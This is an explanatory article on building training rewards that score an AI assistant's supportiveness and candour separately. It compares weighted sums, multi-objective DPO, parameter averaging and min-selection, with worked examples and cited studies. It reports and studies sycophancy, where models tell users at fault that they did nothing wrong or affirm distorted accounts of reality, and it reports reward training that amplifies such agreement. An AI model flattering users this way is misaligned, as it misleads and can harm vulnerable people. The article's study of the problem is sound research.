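# Scoring supportiveness and candour separately when training AI assistants

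## How a training reward is built, and what the two attributes are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that assign probabilities to text and write by picking one likely piece after another. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from the web, books and computer code. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions and keep to a certain manner. In much of post-training, people or other AI systems judge the model's replies, developers convert those judgements into numerical scores, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

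When someone in distress tells an assistant about a quarrel or a regret, the reply can be kind, honest about what that person did, both, or neither. If each reply gets one overall score, a model can earn a high one by telling users that they did nothing wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. One remedy is to score emotional support and honest assessment as two attributes and then combine the scores by an explicit rule. Several candidate rules exist, and they differ in which attribute they favour when a reply cannot have much of both.

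### From judgements to a score

After pretraining, a model only continues text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 and then continues with the governor of Florida. Developers first train such a model on written examples of good answers. They then rely more on comparisons between the model's own answers, since most people can tell which of two poems is better even though few can write a good one.

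In the classic version, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The method takes its name from human feedback, though Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI. Developers then train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a number r. They adjust it until the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choices:

probability that reply 1 beats reply 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

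A gap of zero predicts that each reply wins half the time, and a gap of 2 predicts that reply 1 wins about 88% of the time. The training data records only which reply the rater chose, so rejecting a reply for being false produces the same data as rejecting it for being hurtful.

A reward can also be built without the vote. Developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, or have a language model write it, and a language model acting as *judge* checks each reply against it. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the highest total a reply could reach. Faults are included as criteria with negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging the user's distress, 5 for getting the facts right and −2 for lecturing. A reply that acknowledges the distress, lectures and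 gets the facts wrong then scores (3 − 2) / 8, or 0.125.

Real rubrics are longer. For the medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt and marked every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on those rubrics with five different judges and found that changing only the judge made a substantial difference to the results. Judges may well differ more over how caring a reply is than over answers to questions of knowledge like these.

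### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt, and training shifts probability from some replies to others. GRPO and DPO are two common ways to do this.

Under *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, the policy writes several replies to one prompt and each gets a score. The algorithm then compares the replies with one another. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the "advantage" of reply i is

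Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It does this in small steps, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Four replies that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 0.1 to every score, or doubling every score, would not change these advantages. If all four replies get the same score, their scores have no effect on the policy.

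*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a fresh round of replies at each step. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. Write d for the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the policy now gives a reply, divided by the probability the starting model gave it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

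loss = −log σ(β × (d of the chosen reply − d of the rejected reply))

The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the starting model. The loss falls as the policy favours the chosen reply over the rejected one by more than the starting model did, and the gradient is largest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, the probability of the chosen reply can fall during training, as long as that of the rejected reply falls faster.

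GRPO uses a single number for each reply, and the relative sizes of the gaps between those numbers affect the training. Standard DPO uses only a judgement of which reply in a pair is better. Because each reply here has two scores, both methods need an *aggregation rule* to turn the two scores into one number or one ranking.

### Supportiveness, candour and endorsement

*Supportiveness* here means how well a reply acknowledges the user's feelings and conveys care, whatever it says about the user's conduct. *Candour* means how fully and plainly a reply gives the assessment the facts warrant, including of the user's conduct. *Endorsement* means telling users that they are right or not at fault. This is candid if they were in the right, but endorsement that goes beyond what the facts warrant is a form of *sycophancy*, which also includes flattery and unwarranted agreement.

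Acknowledging a feeling is easy to confuse with endorsing conduct. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two separately in a benchmark called ELEPHANT. In one case, a person frets when people do not text back, and GPT-4o replied that the anxiety was completely understandable. In another, a person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o said it was not and called the intention commendable. ELEPHANT counts both replies as signs of sycophancy, although the first passes no judgement on anything the person did and the second clears the person of wrongdoing.

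Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object to that kind of scoring because it can push models towards coldness. They use two axes, sycophancy and validation. In their running example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A reply can point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent but ignore the frustration, or it can acknowledge the frustration but wrongly agree about the intent. A good reply acknowledges the frustration, even if only briefly, and disputes the claim about intent. The sycophancy axis is close to the reverse of candour. The validation axis is stricter than supportiveness as defined here, because it also penalises replies that exaggerate the user's feelings or override the user's choices.

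There is some direct evidence that a judge can follow the distinction. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They reserved the label "endorse" for replies that clear the writer and name no fault. To check that the label did not just track warmth, they looked at 52 replies that a human annotator had marked as both warm and fault-naming. Each of their two AI judges labelled only 7 of the 52 as endorsement. By contrast, ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation counted 73% to 92% of such replies from Qwen models as validating, even though they told the writer they were at fault.

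Readers do not always distinguish the two attributes. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three studies read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbots. Participants tended to find the chatbots they considered sycophantic empathetic as well. The attributes may also be linked inside models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training for warmth can make a model less accurate. Reports cited in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, show the practical danger. In these conversations, users voiced fear about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their increasingly detached account of reality instead of suggesting a mundane explanation. It should have acknowledged their fear without agreeing with their account.

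The wording of a rubric can determine which of these a "supportiveness" score measures. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), the judge's instructions run from 1 for a blunt or invalidating reply to 5 for a compassionate and emotionally precise one, and explicitly warn against confusing empathy with correctness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues asked Claude Opus for a supportiveness rubric without mentioning sycophancy. The resulting rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position, so it measured endorsement.

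They then used GRPO to train a small Llama model on that rubric and another copy on a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the copy trained for "supportiveness" agreed with users inappropriately 5.98 percentage points more often than the other copy, the largest gap among the twenty values they tried. They had picked those twenty because judges seemed likely to favour sycophancy under them, and some of the gap may come from the opposite rubric pushing agreement down. The figure is a poor guide to commercial training, but the experiment does show that developers can name an attribute correctly and still reward the wrong thing.

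### What a single score mixes up

Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number". That number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) builds on this by arguing that people dislike replies for very different reasons. A reply may be false, slow or unpleasant to read, or it may admit uncertainty. Once these dislikes are combined into one number, the training signal no longer distinguishes between them. If a false reply and a true but unwelcome one both get 4 out of 10, training discourages both equally. A model can then improve its score by removing what raters find uncomfortable while leaving the errors in place, and Parris suggests that sycophancy may arise partly in this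 way.

Parris makes this argument without testing it, and allows that the idea may turn out "useful, irrelevant, or wrong". The proposal is to keep the kinds of judgement in separate channels, and to protect some of them from being traded away when the channels are recombined. Parris most wants to protect the channel for admissions of uncertainty, which are only part of candour, but the same worry applies to candour as a whole. Separate scores do not help much if the designers of the aggregation rule merge them as carelessly as the raters did.

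The evidence on whether raters punish bad news is mixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 804 people stories of everyday conflicts in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. People who read an AI reply that took the narrator's side rated its quality about 9% higher than people who read a reply that agreed with the community rated theirs. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed conflicts from their own lives with an AI model, and the difference was again about 9%.

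Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreeable replies in three public sets of preference data. They took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the last, and it was often largest where the user was right. These averages hide large differences between groups of raters. For moral and interpersonal claims that were plainly invalid, the nearest thing in the data to a user excusing bad conduct, the margin was 23.4 points among the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It was −2.3 points among the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset that samples raters from five countries. Some raters prefer flattery on some questions, and a developer who collects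 only a single overall preference will not know which raters or which questions.

Even a modest tilt in the reward can matter, because training can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved this for an idealised form of training. If the starting model's replies to users with a false belief earn more reward on average when they agree than when they correct, gentle training on that reward makes agreement more common. Their experiments concerned agreement with false beliefs, which is a matter of correctness, but the theorem covers any behaviour that one can flag in a reply, including telling users at fault that they are blameless.

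### One question, three replies

One example is enough to compare the rules. Suppose an anxious user has been reading a partner's private messages for a week without the partner's consent, and asks, "I wasn't wrong, was I?" Suppose also that a fair assessment would find the user at fault. The policy produces three replies, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 for supportiveness and for candour. The scores are invented.

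| Reply | What it tells the user | Supportiveness | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warmly, that anyone so anxious would have looked, and that they did nothing wrong | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| B | Kindly, that the week sounds hard, and that reading the messages was not quite fair to the partner | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C | Bluntly, that they were wrong and invaded the partner's privacy for a week | 0.20 | 0.95 |

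Reply A scores 0.95 because it is warm, not because it clears the user of blame. A reply with the same warmth and an honest verdict would score high on both attributes, and any sensible rule would prefer it. But GRPO can only reinforce replies that the policy has written, and none of the three it wrote here beats another on both attributes. Different aggregation rules will therefore pick different replies, and training will make the chosen kind more common.

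## The case for a weighted sum

The simplest aggregation rule fixes a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplies and adds. With S for a reply's supportiveness score and C for its candour score, the reward is

R = w × S + (1 − w) × C

Optimisation theorists call the weighted sum linear scalarisation. Its main advantage is that anyone can see the trade-off in the formula. With a weight of w on supportiveness and 1 − w on candour, losing one point of supportiveness lowers the total score as much as losing w / (1 − w) points of candour, which is one point at w = 0.5 and three at w = 0.75. This assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which developers have to ensure. Raters who give a single overall score also trade supportiveness against candour, but at an unknown rate. A developer who uses a weighted sum has to state the rate, so critics can object to it.

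Separate scores also help when training goes wrong, because a developer can see which score changed, but they cost more to collect. In *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) puts the extra annotation at two to three times the usual expense.

Some published formulas show how much a critical reader can learn from a sum. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes, without testing it, a helpfulness reward minus a penalty for echoing the user's mood. A sentiment model compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply, and every unit of similarity above 0.3 subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 therefore loses 0.05. A reader can see that this penalty is small and that it doesn't measure whether the reply endorses the user's view, since a reply can share a user's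 sadness and still say that the user was wrong. *Echo-N1* (2025) trains its companion model on an unweighted sum of an empathy reward and a reward for sounding human, with no term for candour.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used a longer sum to reduce sycophancy with GRPO. Four terms reward a model for holding its position when a self-declared expert pushes back, for following the evidence in the prompt, for changing its position when the evidence supports the other side, and for getting facts right. A fifth term subtracts points for hedging and for agreeing with the user's stated opinion. On matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer to check, the formula shifts the weight for correctness to resisting pressure. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, and by up to 17 points on one test with a kind of pressure not used in training. The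 experiment supports weighted sums as a training method, but it does not test the balance between candour and kindness because none of the five terms scores supportiveness.

A developer who is unsure of the right weight can train several models at different weights, read their replies and choose one. The sweep is meant to trace the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other available policy can beat on one attribute without doing worse on the other. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which sweeping w from 0 to 1 reaches every point on the front. Training that penalises moving away from the starting model can meet these conditions.

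### The three replies under different weights

The table below applies the rule to the three replies about the partner's private messages. It also shows how often a policy would write each reply after training if it began by writing each a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues show that, for a single prompt, the final probability of a reply is exactly proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β). β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the table assumes β = 0.05.

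| w | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Final share of A | Final share of B | Final share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.470 | 0.520 | 0.650 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 31% | 19% | 51% |
| 0.52 | 0.566 | 0.526 | 0.560 | 43% | 19% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.500 | 83% | 11% | 6% |

At w = 0.50, the blunt reply C wins. A and C tie at w = 16/31 (about 0.516), and above that the flattering reply A wins. Moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.52 therefore changes the winner from the harshest reply to the most indulgent. A small error by the judge can do the same. If the judge had given A 0.21 for candour instead of 0.15, A would have won at equal weights.

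The penalty makes the switch more gradual, but most of the change still falls between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Jiang and colleagues found similar bunching when they trained a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring compromises was about 5.9 times the smallest. Choosing weights to even out the gaps reduced that ratio to 2.9. In the example above, someone who tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would test just one weight in the range where most of the change happens.

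No choice of weights gives reply B the highest score. If these three replies form the group under GRPO and the weights are equal, their advantages are 0 for A, −1.22 for B and 1.22 for C. Training then makes B less likely, even though it is the only reply that is both fairly kind and partly honest.

### Why reply B never wins

On a chart with supportiveness along the bottom and candour up the side, the straight line from A to C passes through a candour of about 0.58 at B's level of supportiveness, but B has only 0.50. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the geometry in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the sum amounts to moving that line in from the top right until it touches a point. Here it touches A or C first, whatever its slope. In general, a weighted sum can select only points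 on the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the available points. It therefore cannot select a compromise that lies inside that edge, as B does.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) helps explain why. In the decision problems it studies, the corners of the Pareto front are policies that always act the same way in the same situation, and the points between corners are mixtures of those policies. A policy that wrote A half the time and C half the time would average 0.575 for supportiveness and 0.55 for candour, both higher than B's scores. Judged by averages, B is a poor reply, so a weighted sum should not select it.

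Under that mixture, however, half of the people who ask this question hear that they did nothing wrong and the other half get a scolding, and the first group's comfort does not help the second. The proof is sound, but it settles the matter only for someone who cares about average scores across conversations and not about what each person is told. That position is hard to defend when users are distressed, which is one motive for rules that score each reply by its weaker attribute. B would win under such rules.

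A better defence of the weighted sum is that B is not fixed, because a policy can learn to write better mixed replies. If B kept its supportiveness and its candour rose from 0.50 to 0.60, it would score highest at weights between 0.50 and about 0.53. A reply with 0.70 for supportiveness and 0.65 for candour would score highest at weights from 0.375 to about 0.67. One with 0.85 on both would score highest at almost any weight a developer might choose. The definitions allow such a reply, because supportiveness doesn't require endorsement.

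Whether training leads to excellent mixed replies depends on what the policy already writes. If it sometimes produces one, GRPO will reinforce it strongly under a weighted sum. If its mixed replies are all as mediocre as B, training may make them rarer before they improve. Developers can reduce this risk by training first on written examples of replies that are both warm and honest. Mohsin and colleagues took a comparable step before GRPO by training their models on answers written without social pressure.

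Other researchers have tried to reach solutions in the dent in the front directly. Lu and colleagues changed the weights during training, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In one set of GRPO runs that favoured accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average answer became shorter. In runs that began with equal weights, clarity improved but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) keeps the rewards separate instead of summing them, and searches over combinations of models. In a worked example with two rewards, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximised one reward under a constraint on the other and came close to the front, which several existing methods had missed.

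Alternatives to the weighted sum can be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes failed attempts to use non-linear rules with proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO. One rule put more emphasis on whichever objective was doing worst, and a version of it made the training signal too noisy for the algorithm to control. A developer may reasonably prefer the weighted sum, despite its known blind spot, if the alternative does not train reliably.

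### Three ways to put the weights into training

The most direct method is a summed reward. A judge or reward model scores each reply for supportiveness and candour, and the developer passes the weighted total to GRPO or a similar algorithm. Changing the weights requires a new training run, and nothing in the reward stops training from degrading qualities that the sum leaves out.

*Multi-objective DPO* works from a fixed set of pairs instead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived it from the same summed reward. Suppose raters have marked the more supportive reply in each pair, and a separate reward model gives each reply a candour score c. As before, d is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a reply divided by the starting model's. The loss is

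loss = −log σ( (β / w) × (d of chosen − d of rejected) − ((1 − w) / w) × (c of chosen − c of rejected) )

The first part is ordinary DPO with a rescaled β. The second part is the *margin term*, which brings candour into a comparison that raters made on supportiveness alone. The policy has to favour the chosen reply by more than in plain DPO if that reply is also the more candid one. If it is the less candid one, the policy can favour it by less, or even rank it below the other.

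The derivation starts with the best policy for the summed reward, which satisfies wS + (1 − w)C = β × d plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for S gives the supportiveness score in terms of the policy and the candour score. Substituting this into the formula that predicts raters' choices from score gaps cancels the constant, because both replies answer the same prompt.

For example, reply A scores 0.75 higher than reply C on supportiveness, so the formula predicts that raters will call A more supportive about 68% of the time. Plain DPO on such votes would train the policy to favour A. Multi-objective DPO with w = 0.5 also counts candour, on which A scores 0.80 lower. It converges where β × (d of A − d of C) = 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.025, so the policy slightly favours C, as it does with the summed reward.

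When Zhou and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, each model took 4.0 hours of GPU time with this method, against 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the summed reward. The compromises between the two goals were about as good or better. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to answer. The method has the same limits as the weighted sum, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not combine linearly.

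The last method postpones the choice of weight until after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model writes:

parameters of the mix = λ × parameters of copy 1 + (1 − λ) × parameters of copy 2

Changing λ gives a new compromise between supportiveness and candour without further training, so two training runs can replace a separate run for each compromise. Averaging the two copies can work because both start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce a network that outputs nonsense.

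Rame and colleagues tested this on summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists. This is relevant to the argument about reply B because alternating at random between the specialists would only have produced scores on the line. Averaging did about as well as separate training on summed rewards, slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts.

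Parameter averaging has not succeeded everywhere. In Jiang and colleagues' summarisation test, it covered far less of the range of good compromises than ordinary weighted sums did, scoring 0.75 against 3.76 on a standard measure of coverage. They suggest that their small model and short training may partly explain the result.

### A test on psychotherapy replies

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of these methods on emotional support. Its two main attributes are empathy and safety. Safety covers preventing harm, recognising a crisis and staying within one's competence. This is different from candour, because a safe reply can still tell users, wrongly, that they did nothing wrong. But the study resembles the present problem because it sets an attribute that users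 ask for against one that professionals insist on.

Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Of these, 62.7% put empathy first. The team turned 150 of the responses into personas, descriptions of a patient's background and preferences that GPT-5 could act out, and kept 50 of these for testing. They also took 2,979 requests for help from mental health forums on Reddit and set 600 aside for testing. For each remaining request, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote five replies, and GPT-5, playing the patients, ranked them for empathy and for safety. The team paired the best and worst replies on each attribute for training.

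They then compared four versions trained with DPO or its extensions. The first was trained only on the empathy pairs. The second used multi-objective DPO with equal weights of 0.5, with the empathy pairs as data and a safety reward model for the margin. The third, a "joint loss" version, put an empathy pair and a safety pair into a single DPO loss, each with its own weight. The fourth averaged the parameters of an empathy model and a safety model. The comparison also included a model fine-tuned on empathetic replies, the original Mistral model and GPT-4o. For each test question, the 50 simulated patients voted on the better reply from every pair of models.

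| Training method | Average win rate for empathy | Average win rate for safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Parameter averaging | 52.5% | 58.4% |

Training on empathy alone produced by far the most empathetic of the four models, but also the least safe. Compared with that model, multi-objective DPO scored 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety. It matched the joint loss on safety and beat it on empathy, and it beat parameter averaging on both. These results are a good argument for choosing multi-objective DPO over averaging if a developer wants equal weights and one finished model.

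The numbers are less informative about weighted sums in general. A win rate depends on the rivals, so these percentages don't measure how empathetic or safe a model is. The team also tried only one pair of weights and left the safety-only model out of the comparison, so the results don't show whether this compromise lies above a straight line between the two specialist models' scores.

A second experiment used more criteria. One model was trained on safety, empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and patient autonomy. Another was trained on the same criteria without active listening, and a third on safety and four general principles of good conversation. Simulated patients preferred all three to the original model by a wide margin. The model trained on the full set of therapeutic criteria won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference, compared with 56.9% for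 the model trained on conversational principles and 1.1% for the original.

The lead on safety almost disappeared in the second experiment. In the first, multi-objective DPO had beaten the original model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. In the second, the three new models averaged between 51.8% and 53.7% and the original 46.8%, and none of their leads over it was statistically significant. The averages come from a different set of rivals, but the original model was the same in both experiments, so the loss of a significant lead over it is still meaningful. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the loss to spreading the training pressure over more objectives.

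If the weights add up to one, each new criterion reduces the weight left for the others. Empathy, active listening and trust also overlap, so a sum that includes all three may count much the same quality three times. A developer who added "warmth", "validation" and "rapport" alongside candour could dilute candour without meaning to. Beikzadeh and colleagues call safety non-negotiable and argue that including it in the reward stops a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety. A weighted sum can't guarantee that, because a large enough gain in empathy will always offset some loss of safety.

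Six licensed clinicians then compared replies from the original model and the model trained with the full therapeutic criteria on 100 of the test questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, though by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. They agreed with one another very little. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference.

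Excluding ties, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict 71.6% of the time on safety and 70.3% on overall preference. The second figure is weak evidence that the simulated patients are reliable, because GPT-5 picked the trained model every time on the preference questions. The clinicians never compared the empathy-only model with the one trained for both empathy and safety, so the trade-off in the table rests entirely on GPT-5 playing 50 patients. GPT-5 also produced the rankings used to train the models.

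## The case for rewarding the weaker attribute

Under a weighted sum, enough of either warmth or candour can make up for any lack of the other. Supporters of another family of rules think this exchange should be impossible, or should at least require a very large gain in one to offset a small loss in the other. Someone who hears a comforting falsehood still lacks an honest assessment, and someone who gets a harsh verdict still lacks support and may be too hurt to use the verdict. On this view, a reply's score should be close to that of its weaker attribute. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares a conversation to a barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest stave.

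### From the average to the minimum

The *power mean* puts the equal-weight sum and the strictest version of this view into one formula. For a reply with supportiveness S and candour C, both above zero, it is

M_p = ((Sᵖ + Cᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

Reducing p gives the lower score more weight. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which ranks replies as equal weights do. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, √(S × C). At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 2SC / (S + C), which the empathy reward model PERM also uses. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two scores. The three replies about the partner's private messages score as follows.

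| Rule | p | Reply A (flattering) | Reply B (mixed) | Reply C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | approaching −∞ | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Reply B ranks last under the arithmetic mean and first under the other three. It ranks first at any p below about 0.64, so even a mild preference for balance is enough to put it ahead. If the three replies form a GRPO group, scoring by the minimum gives advantages of −0.86 for A, 1.40 for B and −0.54 for C. Training then makes B more common, whereas equal weights made it rarer.

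The change occurs because replies with the same minimum score lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can reach into the dent where B sits. A weighted sum gives a straight line, which cannot reach it. *Divide and Learn* (2026) makes the same point about the Chebyshev rule, a worst-case rule for any number of objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on tuning the software around AI agents, adds that this matters only when the objectives trade off against each other.

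A developer has to take the lower of each reply's two scores before averaging over replies, which gives the half-and-half mixture of A and C only 0.175. If the developer averages each score over replies first, the mixture gets 0.55 and still beats B.

The geometric mean and the minimum both favour B, but they reward improvements to a lopsided reply differently. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, gives the gradient of the geometric mean. A small gain on one attribute raises the overall score in proportion to that overall score divided by the attribute's own score. For reply A, a small gain in candour therefore raises the score about 6.3 times (0.95 / 0.15) as much as an equal gain in supportiveness. Under the minimum, a gain in supportiveness would not raise A's score.

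### Addition as a soft "and"

An earlier proposal gets a similar effect while still adding rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from reward models that learn from comparisons. The numbers such a model outputs have no natural zero, so a reward of 3 means little by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference reply that counts as good enough for the prompt. If its reward is r_ref, then σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that raters would prefer the new reply to the reference. They take the logarithm of that probability for each attribute and add the results. Applied to supportiveness and candour, the rule would be

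R = log σ(r_S − r_S,ref) + log σ(r_C − r_C,ref)

R is the sum of the logarithms of the two probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements of a given reply are independent, that product is the probability that the reply is good enough on both attributes. R ranks replies in the same order as the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

In a worked example, one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes, while another has a 99% chance on one and a 45% chance on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, so a plain sum scores them equally. Multiplying each reply's two probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second. At a penalty strength of 1, training therefore multiplies the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's by about 1.8.

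The transformation also has diminishing returns. Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and a slightly better one does so 99.9% of the time. Training on raw rewards raises the odds of the better reply over the other tenfold, while training on transformed rewards raises them by about 1%. A policy would therefore gain little from making a warm reply warmer. The saturation functions in Rubicon, a system for training on rubrics, have a similar purpose.

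Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small PaLM 2 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the attributes. They counted a reply as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both. The rule produced more wins than the best of nine weighted sums, both after reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 replies from an unchanged model. They credit the gains after light training mainly to the rule favouring replies that do well on both attributes. The gains after heavy training were larger, and for these they also credit the model exploiting fewer flaws in the rewards.

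The rule has no explicit weights, but the choice of reference replies has a similar effect. If a developer lowers the reference for one attribute, that attribute becomes easier to satisfy, and training then concentrates on the other. A developer who used this rule for candour would have to decide which reply is candid enough, and that decision could affect training as much as any weight.

### Training on the best-balanced of eight replies

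Tu and colleagues applied the minimum itself to emotional support. They call the rule *min-selection*. It is also called MINT, but an unrelated empathy model has the same name. They took 300 conversations from ESConv, a collection of dialogues between people in distress and human supporters, and first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the supporters. At each supporter's turn, this model wrote eight candidate replies. Temporary instructions to focus on the task or on rapport kept the replies from being nearly identical.

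A second, unmodified Llama-3.1-8B model judged the candidate replies, giving each a practical score and an emotional score from 0 to 1. The practical score covered how concrete the help was, whether it offered a usable next step and how well it fitted the situation. The emotional score covered validation of feelings, a warm and patient tone, and good timing. Tu and colleagues ranked the candidates by the lower of their two scores, using the sum to break ties, and took the top candidate as the chosen reply and the bottom one as the rejected reply. They dropped any turn where the lower scores of these two replies differed by less than 0.25, which left 1,956 pairs for training with ordinary DPO.

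Given replies A, B and C, this procedure would train the policy to prefer B over A, whereas selecting by the equal-weight sum would train it to prefer C over B. The rule can reject a lopsided reply such as A, but it can also reject a balanced, bad reply that scores 0.1 on both attributes, so Tu and colleagues' description of the rejected reply as the most lopsided one doesn't always hold.

On 406 turns from 30 conversations kept out of training, the model did much better than the fine-tuned model it started from.

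| Average score | Fine-tuned starting model | After min-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Emotional quality | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Weaker of the two | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Gap between the two | 0.26 | 0.16 |

In a second test, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with no prior fine-tuning played the seller in haggling over second-hand goods. The two scores measured the seller's advantage in the deal and the warmth of its language. The weaker score rose from 0.583 to 0.657 over 103 turns.

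Min-selection's lead shrank over whole conversations. Each model held 30 conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated person seeking support. On the weaker score, min-selection led the fine-tuned starting model by 0.235 at the first turn and by 0.145 on average over all the turns. But the starting model was a weak baseline, and its replies grew colder and less helpful as conversations went on. The original Llama model, without fine-tuning, stayed warm throughout and became more helpful. Min-selection led it by 0.328 at the first turn, but the lead was gone by the fifth. Averaged over the conversations, the original model's weaker score was slightly higher, at 0.315 against 0.292. In the negotiations, the lead over the original Gemma model fell from 0.077 at the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns.

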